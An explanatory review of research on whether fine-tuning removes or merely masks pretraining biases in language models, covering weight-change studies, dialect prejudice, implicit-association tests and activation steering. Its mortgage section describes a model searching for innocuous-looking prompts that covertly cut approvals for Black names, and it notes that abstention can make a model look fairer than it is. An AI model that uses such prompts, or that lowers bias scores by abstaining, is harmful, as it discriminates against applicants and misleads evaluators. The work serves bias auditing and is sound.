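A weaker penalty can allow an answer to become likely even if its initial probability is one in a thousand. It also lets the model change more in other ways, including towards answers that the reward model overrates.

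These are also best cases, because of the sampling problem mentioned earlier. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) sets out a gradient in which a correct answer contributes nothing if it is never sampled. If a model samples 16 answers to a prompt, an answer with probability 0.001 will appear only about 1.6% of the time. SFT doesn't have this problem, because the developer supplies the correct answer in the training data. This gives SFT an advantage in correcting factual errors when the truth is very rare in the model's own output.

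The formula applies to each prompt separately, and it doesn't change the probabilities when every answer to a prompt earns the same reward. A model that learned its answers to each prompt independently could therefore reach the optimum on all the training prompts and remain just as biased on the rest. Real models use the same weights for all prompts, so raising the probability of the neutral answer to one question usually affects answers to others too. Whether the effect extends from direct questions about a group to other tasks, such as writing job references, depends on which shared features the training changed, which the formula doesn't show. The rise from 0.30 to 0.76 could come from a weaker association or from a bypass like the one in GPT-2.

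### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage of training and found that reinforcement learning changed far fewer weights than SFT. Reinforcement learning, in which they included DPO and similar methods, left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, whereas SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning did change were spread through almost every weight matrix. When the researchers reran the training and allowed only those weights to change, they got nearly the same model.

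How many weights changed depended more on the training data than on the algorithm. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that SFT trains on answers written by experts, while reinforcement learning trains on the model's own. Mukherjee and colleagues found that SFT on a model's own correct answers left about 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty made almost no difference (68.8% unchanged without it, 69.8% with it). Longer training changed more weights, but in the run they followed, the unchanged share levelled off at around 80%.

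Later work shows that these percentages depend heavily on how changes are counted. Most of the models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with so few digits that an update smaller than a few tenths of a percent of a weight is lost to rounding. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, used a test designed for this format and found a smaller share of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning. When they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated training in a 32-bit format and got equally good models with no sparsity. *What Broke & Why* (2026) used a much higher threshold, counting only changes larger than 1% of the typical spread of weights in a matrix.

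| Source | What counts as a changed weight | Unchanged after reinforcement learning | Unchanged after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues | A difference above 0.00001 | 68.5–96% | 6–15% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Any difference in the stored 16-bit value | 36–92% | 0.6–18.8% |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Any difference in 32-bit training | No sparsity | Not reported |
| *What Broke & Why* | A difference above 1% of the matrix's standard deviation | 100% | Not reported |

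So it looks doubtful that reinforcement learning trains a small, separate subnetwork. A safer claim is that it usually makes smaller changes than supervised fine-tuning. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares the two methods more fairly than most studies, because it uses the same two Qwen models, dataset size and number of training steps for both. Reinforcement learning changed the weights substantially less in both models.

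### Where the changes fall

The two methods also change the weight matrices differently. A weight matrix amplifies its input strongly along some directions and weakly along others, and singular value decomposition separates these directions. Zhu and colleagues found that SFT noticeably rotated the strongest directions and altered how much they amplify. Reinforcement learning barely changed either, and it tended to update weights other than those that contribute most to the strongest directions. Most of this evidence comes from training on maths and code, where a program can check the answer, but two Llama models trained on preferences, one of them with DPO, showed the same pattern.

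The starting model largely determined which weights changed. Five reinforcement learning runs from one model, using different data and algorithms, changed sets of weights that overlapped more than chance would predict. When the researchers scrambled the internal arrangement of certain layers in another model without changing what those layers computed, the overlap in those layers fell to chance. A developer therefore can't infer much about what a model learned by looking at which weights changed, because very different training can change similar sets of weights.

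*ISO* (2026) confirms that reinforcement learning leaves the amplification strengths nearly fixed, but reports that the model acquires new behaviour through changes in the associated directions. A matrix can compute something different when these directions change, even if all its strengths stay the same, so stable strengths don't show that the model's knowledge is unchanged.

### Staying close to the base model

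Shenfeld and colleagues tested how such differences affect a model's existing abilities. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, science questions and tool use, with dozens of settings each for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks, including TruthfulQA. When the two methods reached similar performance on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier abilities, while the SFT models lost a good deal, especially after maths training.

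"RL's Razor" argues that, among the many ways to do well on a new task, reinforcement learning tends towards the one closest to the starting model in KL divergence, even without an explicit KL penalty. Suppose a model gives neutral answer A with probability 0.2, neutral answer B with probability 0.1, and a stereotyped answer with probability 0.7. If only the neutral answers earn reward, and both earn it in full, ideal reinforcement learning removes the stereotyped answer and keeps A and B in their original two-to-one ratio. The KL divergence from the starting model is then ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. If an SFT dataset always uses B, training pushes the probability of B towards 1, and the divergence approaches ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3. Both methods remove the stereotyped answer on this prompt, but SFT moves the model almost twice as far by this measure.

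The shift in a model's outputs on the new task predicted forgetting well. Measured as KL divergence, this shift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification task and 71% in the language models. Measures of change in the weights explained only 34% to 58% in the toy task, and measures of change in the activations explained about as little. Some large weight changes caused no forgetting, while some small ones did. The size of an update was also a poor guide to its effects in Lee and colleagues' DPO model, where toxicity halved although the weights barely changed.

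Staying close to the base model preserves knowledge that the developer wants to keep, but it would presumably also preserve prejudices and errors that don't affect the reward, because nothing in the training favours removing them. This is an inference from Shenfeld and colleagues' result, since they measured abilities, not biases.

SFT doesn't have to move a model further from its starting point than reinforcement learning does, however. In the toy task, SFT on correct labels chosen to keep the model as close as possible to its starting point caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's balance of learning and forgetting. The choice of training answers mattered more than the choice of algorithm, so the people who assemble the data have much of the responsibility for how far a correction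 reaches.

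## Do biases from pretraining still show after fine-tuning?

If fine-tuning usually leaves a model close to its base, two base models with different biases should stay different even after training on the same data. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) tested this with cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. One example is anchoring, where an estimate shifts towards an irrelevant number.

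### Swapping the fine-tuning data

Itzhak and colleagues fine-tuned two base models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, a design they call cross-tuning. The released fine-tuned version of OLMo was trained on Tulu-2, and that of T5 on Flan. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the starting values of the trained weights. If the dataset determines a model's biases, models trained on the same dataset should have similar biases, whereas if the base model determines them, models with the same base should.

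They tested 32 biases, each by comparing a neutral prompt with one that contains a trigger. The neutral anchoring prompt asks a manager what share of the testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. For 30 of the biases, the score is:

m = k(a₁ − a₂) / max(a₁, a₂)

Here a₁ is the answer to the neutral prompt and a₂ is the answer to the prompt with the trigger. The factor k is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model is biased in the direction people usually are. Scores run from −1 to 1, and 0 means the trigger made no difference.

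The 32 scores place each model at a point in a 32-dimensional space. A silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits those points by comparing each model's average distance from the other models in its group with its average distance from the models in the other group. The score ranges from −1 to 1.

| How the models were grouped | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, one score per test scenario |
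|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction dataset | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The base model predicted a model's biases better than the instruction dataset did, but models grouped only weakly by base (0.104). Models with the same base were on average 1.18 apart, compared with 1.33 for models with different bases. On the scenario scores, grouping by dataset also did significantly better than chance, so the instruction data had some effect too. Itzhak and colleagues found that the base model was also the better predictor among versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had fully fine-tuned, so the result is probably not due to their own use of LoRA.

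Fine-tuning still changed some individual scores a lot. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable it is and not by its logic. On logically valid arguments, the original developers' fine-tuning changed OLMo's belief bias score from 0.04 to −0.32 and T5's from −0.03 to 0.50. Neither base model had shown much of this bias, so it is a stretch to say that fine-tuning merely uncovered it. Itzhak and colleagues have to assume a "latent" bias in the base model that the tests can't detect.

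The swapped models give that assumption some support. Averaged over three seeds, OLMo scored −0.20 after training on Tulu-2 and −0.23 after Flan, while T5 scored 0.08 after Tulu-2 and 0.10 after Flan. The same data pushed the two models in opposite directions, so the base model seems to influence how a model responds to fine-tuning even where its own score is near zero. (The near-zero scores may also mean that the base models couldn't do the task. They got 28.6% and 23.0% on MMLU, a four-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%.)

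OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pretraining data, so these results can't separate the effects of the two. Some scores also depended heavily on the seed. Three OLMo models trained on the same data scored −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 for status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Most importantly for this topic, the average stereotyping score was between −0.06 and 0.02 in all four combinations. The experiment is good evidence that base models affect behaviour after fine-tuning, but it provides very little evidence about social prejudice.

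### Named race and unnamed race

The evidence on social prejudice mostly compares explicit bias, which a model shows when asked directly about a group, with implicit bias, which it shows in indirect tasks. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 versions of five models short texts in African American English or Standardized American English, with openings such as "I be so happy when I wake up" or "I am so happy when I wake up". They then measured which adjectives each model associated with the writer. These prompts never mentioned race. In a separate test, the researchers asked the models about African Americans by name.

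The adjectives came from a series of studies of Americans' racial stereotypes that began in 1933. The models' associations most closely matched what people reported in 2012 when the prompt named the group, but most closely matched the stereotypes of 1933 when only the dialect differed. The strongest associations of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". In GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models trained with human feedback, the strongest associations were all positive for the named group and all negative for the dialect.

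The dialect also affected the models' decisions. They matched writers of African American English to less prestigious jobs and chose the death penalty for them more often in hypothetical murder trials. Tests with garbled text and with other dialects, such as Appalachian English, suggested that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback hides a model's racism without removing it. But they compared finished models, and GPT-4 differs from GPT-2 in far more than human feedback, so the comparison is weak evidence about what that training did.

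### The same model before and after

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, ran the missing experiment. They started from the base version of Llama 3 8B and trained copies of it with DPO and two other preference methods, ORPO and RLOO. The training data were Anthropic's public examples of more and less helpful or harmless answers. For each trait t, they calculated an association score by averaging over many pairs of texts with the same meaning:

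q(t) = average of ln[P(t | African American English text) / P(t | standard English text)]

A positive score means the model associates the trait more with African American English. The researchers plotted these scores against how favourably people rate each trait. An unbiased model would produce a flat line at zero.

Base Llama 3 associated both the most and the least favourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. None of the three fine-tuning methods changed this pattern much. Mistral 7B started with a different pattern, which DPO also left largely intact. Longer training and other preference datasets made little difference. The associations were easier to change when the prompt named a racial group.

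With DPO on Llama 3, scores on texts with matched meanings rose by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Almost every trait moved by the same amount, so the traits kept their positions relative to one another. In the test that named racial groups, traits moved by very different amounts (standard deviation 0.232), but the variation was nearly as high (0.201) on dialect texts whose meanings did not match. The claim that dialect bias barely changes therefore holds best for the matched texts.

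DPO changed the model less when SFT came first. After SFT on 100,000 instruction examples, DPO moved the matched scores by an average of 0.053, compared with 0.175 without SFT, and the scores for named groups by −0.032, compared with −0.365. Developers commonly run the stages in this order, which may limit what their preference training can correct.

Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's own assistant, had much more post-training than any of these copies. On matched texts, its line was perhaps the flattest of all, but it lay entirely below zero because the model associated nearly every trait, good or bad, more with standard English. Barnhart and colleagues interpret this as a new bias replacing the old one. It could also be a partial success, since a uniform shift across traits is less like a stereotype than a shift that depends on how favourable each trait is.

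These experiments used LoRA and models of at most 8 billion parameters. The preference data were about harmlessness in general, and few examples probably rewarded equal treatment of dialects. Translating 74,806 of the examples into African American English shifted the scores but did not remove the underlying pattern. The results are fairly strong evidence that ordinary preference data leave dialect prejudice in place, but much weaker evidence about what data designed to reduce it could do.

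### Word associations during alignment

Psychologists measure implicit bias in people with the Implicit Association Test, which records how quickly someone pairs groups with attributes. Bai, Wang and colleagues adapted the idea for models in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024; final version 2025). *Could you be wrong* (2025) describes a test in which the model receives two names, such as John and Sara, and must match them with words from a list that might include "professional", "baby" and "kitchen". Most of the models that passed explicit tests of bias still made stereotyped pairings.

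These pairings also predicted how the models chose between two people in a related decision. GPT-4 was less likely to make a biased decision when it did not have to compare people, though some bias remained. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more biased results than one who asks it to assess each applicant separately.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit vs. Implicit*, used a similar test to track both kinds of bias through training. In their implicit test, a model gets a shuffled list of ten words, five for each group, and chooses one to go beside each of two attributes, such as "good" and "bad". The answer counts as stereotyped only if both choices match the stereotype. In the explicit test, the model reads a complete sentence stating the stereotype and rates it on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Only the two "agree"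 options count as stereotyped. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among six released models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

| Stereotype | Implicit test | Explicit test |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupation | 0.73–1.00 | 0.00–0.55 |
| Gender and career or family | 0.48–0.94 | 0.00–0.38 |
| Disability | 0.49–0.91 | 0.00–0.17 |
| Age | 0.45–0.86 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Gender and science or arts | 0.43–0.79 | 0.00–0.14 |
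| Race | 0.27–0.46 | 0.00–0.01 |

The implicit scores are hard to interpret without knowing what an unbiased model would score. A model that gave one blank to each group but chose between them at random would score 0.5. A model that picked any two of the ten words at random would score about 0.28 (5/10 × 5/9). Against the 0.5 baseline, the scores for gender and occupation are strong evidence of a stereotype in all six models, but the scores for race are no evidence of one in any of them.

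To see what alignment does, Zhao and colleagues trained the base versions of Llama 3.2 1B and 3B with DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness data and tested them for explicit and implicit bias every 100 steps. Explicit bias fell almost to zero, while implicit bias stayed within a fixed range. They stopped training when explicit bias had nearly disappeared, so we don't know how more training would have affected implicit bias.

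Alignment can't fully explain the gap, though. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.03 on the explicit test and about 0.72 on the implicit one. The released version averaged 0.21 across the six explicit tests, higher than the base version. Zhao and colleagues found that explicit bias fell and implicit bias rose as base models got larger and were trained on more text. Perhaps a large base model was trained on enough objections to stereotypes to disagree with them when they appear as statements, but still learned the associations. Another possible explanation is that base models often failed to give a rating because they aren't trained to follow instructions.

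### Abstention can look like fairness

A model can also lower its bias score by declining to answer. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, 2026) studied this in 30 models with two sets of questions. BBQ, a widely used benchmark, describes a situation and offers three answers: a stereotyped one, its opposite and "unknown". In its ambiguous questions, the description doesn't give enough information to decide, so "unknown" is correct. UnQover also asks questions that the text can't settle, but offers only two answers, neither of them "unknown".

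On BBQ's ambiguous questions, the bias score is:

s = 100 × (1 − u) × (2f − 1)

Here u is the share of "unknown" answers and f is the share of stereotyped answers among the rest. Suppose a base model never chooses "unknown" and gives the stereotyped answer 70% of the time. Its score is 40. If fine-tuning makes it choose "unknown" for 90% of the questions, and it still gives the stereotyped answer to 70% of the others, its score falls to 4. The score is ten times lower, but the model is just as biased when it gives an answer other than "unknown".

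Several model families showed a similar pattern. In Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B, instruction tuning changed more than half of the base model's definite answers to ambiguous questions to "unknown". On UnQover, which didn't offer that option, stereotyped preferences reappeared in tuned models, especially small ones. GPT-4o mini often chose "unknown" on BBQ but leaned towards the female answer on UnQover's gender questions. A few heavily tuned models declined to choose even when given only two answers.

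BBQ also has questions where the description gives enough information to answer. The score for these excludes "unknown" answers, so it is 100 × (2f − 1). Abstaining more often therefore doesn't automatically reduce it. The table gives both scores for some of the models. A positive score means the answers lean towards the stereotype, a negative score means they lean against it, and 0 is neutral.

| Base model | Ambiguous questions, before and after tuning | Clear questions, before and after tuning |
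|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.59 → 1.38 | 31.37 → 4.78 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −3.89 → 5.83 | 2.69 → 8.62 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.95 → 0.51 | 14.31 → −1.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.95 → 15.71 | 17.67 → 30.97 |

On clear questions, the stereotyped share of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, excluding "unknown", fell from about 66% to 52%, which looks like a real reduction in bias. Llama 3.2 3B got worse, partly because tuning replaced more of its anti-stereotyped answers than its stereotyped ones with "unknown". The model became more cautious, but a larger share of its remaining answers was stereotyped.

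Jeong and colleagues also compared the internal representations of base and tuned models, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when both encode their inputs in the same way, up to a simple transformation. Corresponding layers scored above 0.94 on average, which the researchers take as a sign that tuning suppresses stereotyped associations without removing them. The behaviour on UnQover is better evidence for this conclusion, because the similarity measure covers the whole representation and could stay high even if the small part that encodes a particular stereotype had changed.

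Abstention is still an improvement in some settings. If a user asks which of two strangers committed a theft and gives no evidence, "unknown" is the right answer, whatever associations the model has. Abstaining is a fault when the text contains the answer. And if a product requires the model to choose, fine-tuning that mainly taught it to abstain gives very little protection against biased answers.

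### A headline that its own figures contradict

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest claim about recent models, which is that they counter stereotypes when asked explicitly but reproduce them in implicit tasks. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, a security vendor with a commercial interest in the weaknesses of standard safety training. They gave seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Grok 4.1, about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias, from gender to caste. A model's stereotype score is the share of the prompts it answered where it made the stereotyped choice.

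The table gives the range of scores across the seven models for six of the seven tasks.

| Task | What the model can answer | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision (explicit) | One of two identities, in one word | 0.91–1.00 |
| Plausibility (explicit) | One of two sentences | 0.16–0.82 |
| Fill in the blank (implicit) | An identity from a list | 0.99–1.00 |
| Sentence completion (implicit) | Free text with a set sentiment | 0.57–0.99 |
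| Role assignment (implicit) | Which of two people gets which role | 0.07–0.98 |
| Story continuation (implicit) | A stereotyped, neutral or distracting option | 0.15–0.38 |

The decision task asks about groups directly, such as which of two people from different groups should sit and eat with the village elders. The models refused 16.1% of these prompts on average, and when they answered, they made the stereotyped choice 98% of the time. Four of the seven models scored higher on average on the explicit tasks than on the implicit ones. The paper's most prominent example, a gap of 0.426 for GPT-5.4-mini, is also in the wrong direction, since the model scored 1.00 on explicit decisions and 0.574 on sentence completion.

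Kumar and colleagues reply that models suppress explicit bias by refusing, and that the score excludes refusals. But refusals were almost as common on sentence completion, at 9.7%. Some of the decision scores are also based on few answers. For example, GPT-OSS-120B's score of 1.00 comes from 136 scored answers to a set of 2,478 prompts.

Whether the model can give a neutral answer predicts these scores better than whether the task is explicit. Scores were close to 1 when the model had to name an identity. They were lowest in the only one of these tasks with a neutral option, where choosing randomly among the three continuations would give 0.33. The role-assignment task also tells the model to assign the roles "based on common societal perceptions", so a model that answers with a stereotype may only be following the instruction.

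Claude Haiku 4.5 partly fits the headline finding, scoring 0.16 on plausibility and 0.87 on sentence completion. Another of the paper's findings is more convincing because it compares prompts within a single task. When filling in blanks, the models refused 8.7% of the prompts that paired caste with a negative description, such as "polluted", but only 1.0% of those with a positive one, such as "pure". For race, the figures were 13.6% and 3.4%. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the models to avoid insults more than compliments, even though calling only one caste pure implies much the same ranking as calling the others polluted.

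The paper also reports more stereotyping on subjects that few benchmarks cover. Caste, which has one benchmark, averaged 0.73, while race, which has seven, averaged 0.61. This would be expected if developers mainly correct what they can measure. But the pattern is loose, since gender has eight benchmarks and geography has one, yet both averaged about 0.65.

### Which gaps could come from the test format?

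The same problem affects Zhao and colleagues' comparison. Their explicit test lets the model answer "neutral", which counts as unbiased, while their implicit test makes it choose names. On age, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.00 on the explicit test and 0.86 on the implicit one. That gap could shrink if the implicit test had an option such as "no association", or if the explicit test made the model choose between a stereotype and its reverse. The change during DPO is less affected by this problem because the researchers used the same two tests throughout, but a model that learned only to answer "neutral" more often would show the same change.

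The contrast between BBQ and UnQover has a similar weakness, because the two sets differ in their questions as well as their answer options. UnQover's lack of an "unknown" option may not be what causes the difference in results. A cleaner experiment would remove "unknown" from the BBQ questions and change nothing else. Bai and colleagues' findings include an effect of format, with more bias when models compare people than when they assess them one at a time.

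The dialect studies are the least vulnerable to this problem. Both of their tests measure the probabilities a model assigns to the same adjectives, and the model can't decline to assign them. The tests differ only in the cue, which is a named group in one and a way of writing in the other. The main difficulty is that the scores for named groups are noisier, because there are only a few words for naming a racial group but thousands of dialect texts. For now, dialect prejudice is probably the best behavioural evidence that a bias from pretraining can outlast fine-tuning that improves what a model writes about the same group.

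### What fine-tuning does improve

Some reductions in bias are not just the result of models abstaining more often. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models favoured their own group and disparaged others, but only some of the fine-tuned models did. The prompts didn't include a question about a group or a neutral option. Together with Llama 3.1 8B's results on clear questions, this is reasonable evidence that fine-tuning can make a model less biased even when it doesn't abstain.

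Reducing explicit bias is useful even where implicit associations remain. People ask chatbots direct questions about women, immigrants or disabled people, and an assistant that no longer endorses a stereotype does less harm in those conversations. The explicit and implicit scores both measure behaviour, so it would be a mistake to treat only the implicit score as showing the model's real attitude. Which score matters more depends on what people use the model for.

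Many uses of models resemble the indirect tests of bias more than the direct ones. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) told models to adopt personas from different social groups and found negligible, mostly random differences in their MMLU scores. The models showed clearer signs of bias when grading a user's answers, and pronounced bias when giving advice on salary negotiations. An assistant with access to earlier conversations may already have details such as a user's gender or origin, so its advice about pay could be biased even if the user mentions neither when asking.

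## What happens to biased associations inside models whose answers look fair?

Several research groups have looked for biased associations in the activations of models whose answers seem fair. They usually find something, but it's often less clear whether it is a bias.

### Training a model out of gender stereotypes

The simplest test is to measure an association, fine-tune the model against it and measure again. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) did this with three open assistants, using more than 12,000 examples chosen to reduce gender bias. They gave each model openings such as "My friend is a nurse" and had a larger model label each continuation as female, male or neutral. The score for a job is the number of female continuations minus the number of male ones, divided by the total. In Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning moved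 the score for "electrician" from −0.90 to −0.17.

Researchers computed a gender direction in the model's activations from word pairs such as "woman" and "man", then measured where the activations for each job fell along it. After fine-tuning, the jobs were slightly less spread out along this direction, but still more spread out than along random directions. Their order along the gender direction still matched the stereotypes in the original model's outputs.

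The researchers then removed the gender direction v, a vector of length 1, from every activation h:

h̃ = h − (h · v)v

Removing this direction from the original model reduced the difference between jobs in its outputs from 0.44 to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as fine-tuning achieved. So the model uses this direction when it writes about men and women. But removing it probably makes all gendered text less likely, including text that isn't stereotyped.

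Stereotypes came back when the prompt asked the fine-tuned model to describe the person as people would have in the 1950s, reflecting the gender roles of the time, and the difference between jobs rose to 0.39. It is hard to count this against the correction, since the prompt asks for stereotypes and a model trained on some history should be able to supply them. The results for bedtime stories are more worrying. The fine-tuned model's stories about a nurse or an electrician were no less biased than before fine-tuning, although its short reading exercises for language learners had improved from 0.28 to 0.08. A bedtime story is an ordinary request, so this correction failed the first test of depth, which is whether it carries over to new situations.

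### Equal decisions on mortgages

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied mortgage approval, a decision in which race should make no difference. Their paper is a preliminary draft, and both work at the Bank of England. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications. Each pair had the same income, credit score, loan and county but different names, one typical of Black Americans and one of White Americans. Gemma 3 12B, an instruction-tuned model from Google, had to answer "A" to approve or "B" to deny.

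The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. The decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name.

The researchers then compared the activations at the last token of each prompt. For each layer l, they calculated the average difference within pairs:

μₗ = average of (h_Black − h_White)

The length of this vector grew from almost 0 at the first layer to about 1,200 at the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 at the last. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies information about race and then suppresses it. However, activations also tend to grow from layer to layer. The vector was only about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it seems to have grown roughly in step with them between those layers.

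To test whether the difference could affect decisions, they used it for activation steering:

h̃ₗ = hₗ + dαμₗ

Here d is +1 to push an application towards the average for Black names and −1 to push it towards the average for White names. The strength α went up to 40. In a sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 applications with White names. At the highest strength, pushing these towards the Black average at layers 18 to 24 turned almost all of them into denials. Pushing applications with Black names towards the White average had much less effect.

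An α of 1 corresponds to the average difference that the names actually make. The strongest push was 40 times that difference, or roughly 40% of the size of the whole activation, which may put the model in a state that no real application would produce. Something like this apparently happened in Llama 3.1 8B. At the layers most sensitive to steering, "A" and "B" together received less than half of the probability, even though the prompt allowed no other answer. So the experiment shows that an extreme push along this direction can reverse a decision, but not that the model is close to discriminating in normal use.

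### The cross-layer and placebo tests

Steering at the late layers of Gemma 3 had little effect, even though the difference between the names was largest there. To test whether this late difference was just noise, Tripathy and Buckmann added the difference vectors from layers 40 to 46 at layer 24, where steering did work. The vectors from layers 44 and 46 reversed a larger share of approvals than layer 24's own vector did at the same α, and the vector from layer 46 reversed every approval at an α of only 10. They infer that the late layers still carry information relevant to the decision, but that the model has learned not to use it there.

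This comparison is flawed because the late vectors are longer. The same α therefore gives a harder push, and some of their greater effect may come from length alone. The placebo tests used difference vectors calculated from pairs of names within the same racial group. These vectors reversed far fewer approvals, but they were also much shorter, which may explain part of the difference. Scaling all the vectors to the same length, and including a random vector of that length as a control, would show how much the direction matters.

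Qwen2.5 14B also made equal decisions while the internal difference between names grew across its layers. But steering was most effective on applications with Black names, the reverse of the asymmetry in Gemma. If the asymmetry came from prejudices common in web text, it should presumably point the same way in both models. The reversal suggests that it depends at least partly on the details of each model.

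The study also doesn't show what instruction tuning did. The base version of Gemma 3 approved every application regardless of credit risk, so it isn't a useful comparison, and Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that the role of tuning is unclear.

### Finding prompts that bring out the bias

Another of their experiments changed only the prompt, so it doesn't depend on artificial activations. A second model, Gemma 4 31B, searched for instructions that didn't openly ask for racial bias but would lower the mortgage model's approvals for Black names and not for White ones. The table shows the best prompt from each of four searches, tested on 500 new pairs.

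| What the prompt favours | Approved, White names | Approved, Black names |
|---|---|---|
| Names and regional markers like those of past successful borrowers | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| A name and location that fit the area's established homeowners | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| A conventional career and place of residence | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| Applicants who seem familiar and dependable | 19.6% | 17.8% |

The two prompts with the largest gaps include an instruction to consider the applicant's name, which is close to asking the model to discriminate. The last prompt produced almost no gap. The third is the most concerning because it doesn't mention names, and a lender could plausibly write something like it without meaning any harm. With that prompt, applicants with Black names were approved at half the rate of otherwise identical applicants, and a test using the original prompt would have missed this.

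Tripathy and Buckmann also got the model to deny applicants with Black names by training just 5,888 added parameters. This is weaker evidence of hidden prejudice, because fine-tuning could probably teach a model to discriminate on any trait it can infer from a name.

### Who a model represents as competent

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They built an "expertise vector" by averaging a model's activations on statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracting the average for statements by beginners. A user's expertise score is how far the activation at the end of their message lies along this vector. The messages were 2,000 questions about work, each followed by a description of the user, such as "I'm a woman, and I'm a developer".

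The vector does affect decisions. In a separate hiring task, Gemma 2 2B recommended hiring 49.6% of candidates. Adding the vector raised this to 74.6%, and subtracting it lowered it to 24.8%.

Instruction tuning generally raised the expertise scores but left the groups in much the same order, as we would expect if tuning preserves the base model's associations. The order doesn't always match familiar prejudices, though. For example, Gemma 2 9B gave higher scores to users who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or on a low income. In the hiring task, Fuentes and Mueller found no significant differences by race or gender in either hiring rates or expertise scores, which weakens their conclusion that internal measures reveal biases that don't show in behaviour.

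The clearest difference in behaviour was by income. The instruction-tuned models wrote simpler answers for users who said they had a low income, a consistent gap that the base models didn't have. Tuning seems to have created this bias, so fine-tuning can add biases as well as hide them.

A model's internal association can even be the opposite of its answer. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, gave four models pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. When required to guess, the models called 72% to 97% of the babysitters male, although their activations often leaned female. The female association peaked in the middle layers and weakened before the output. The models suppressed the stereotype that babysitters are women, but replaced it with a bias towards answering "male".

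### When alignment makes a word association stronger

The studies so far suggest that fine-tuning can leave an association in place while reducing its effect on answers. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) report in *Aligned but Blind* that alignment even made one kind of stereotyped answer more common. They compared the base and aligned versions of Llama 3 70B on 9,232 prompts, closely matching the implicit and explicit prompts in length and wording.

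In an implicit prompt, the model is given two words, one of them negative, such as "walkman" and "grenade", and must write "black" next to one and "white" next to the other. The negative words are unpleasant adjectives, weapons and terms for guilt. An explicit prompt states such a pairing, and the model must say whether it agrees. An unbiased model would pair "black" with the negative word in 50% of implicit prompts and agree with none of the explicit stereotypes.

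| Llama 3 70B | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | 49.6% | 8.13% |
| Implicit bias | 64.1% | 91.4% |

The researchers always took each model's most probable output, so a model that only slightly favoured the stereotype on every prompt would score 100%. The rise from 64.1% to 91.4% therefore means the preference became more consistent, but not necessarily much stronger.

To find out why this happened, Sun and colleagues used activation patching on the smaller Llama 3 8B. They recorded the activation for "black" or "white" while the model processed a prompt. They then copied it over a placeholder in a new question, which asked whether the placeholder referred to race or color, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed:

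race-blind score = change in P("color") − change in P("race")

They averaged the changes over all the layers they took activations from. A positive score means the activation pushes the model towards "color", and a negative score means it pushes the model towards "race".

| Where the activation came from | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit prompt with "black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
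| The same, with an instruction to treat the words as colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Implicit prompt with names such as DeShawn and Jake | −0.038 | −0.345 |
| Explicit prompt with "black" and "white" | −0.051 | 0.005 |

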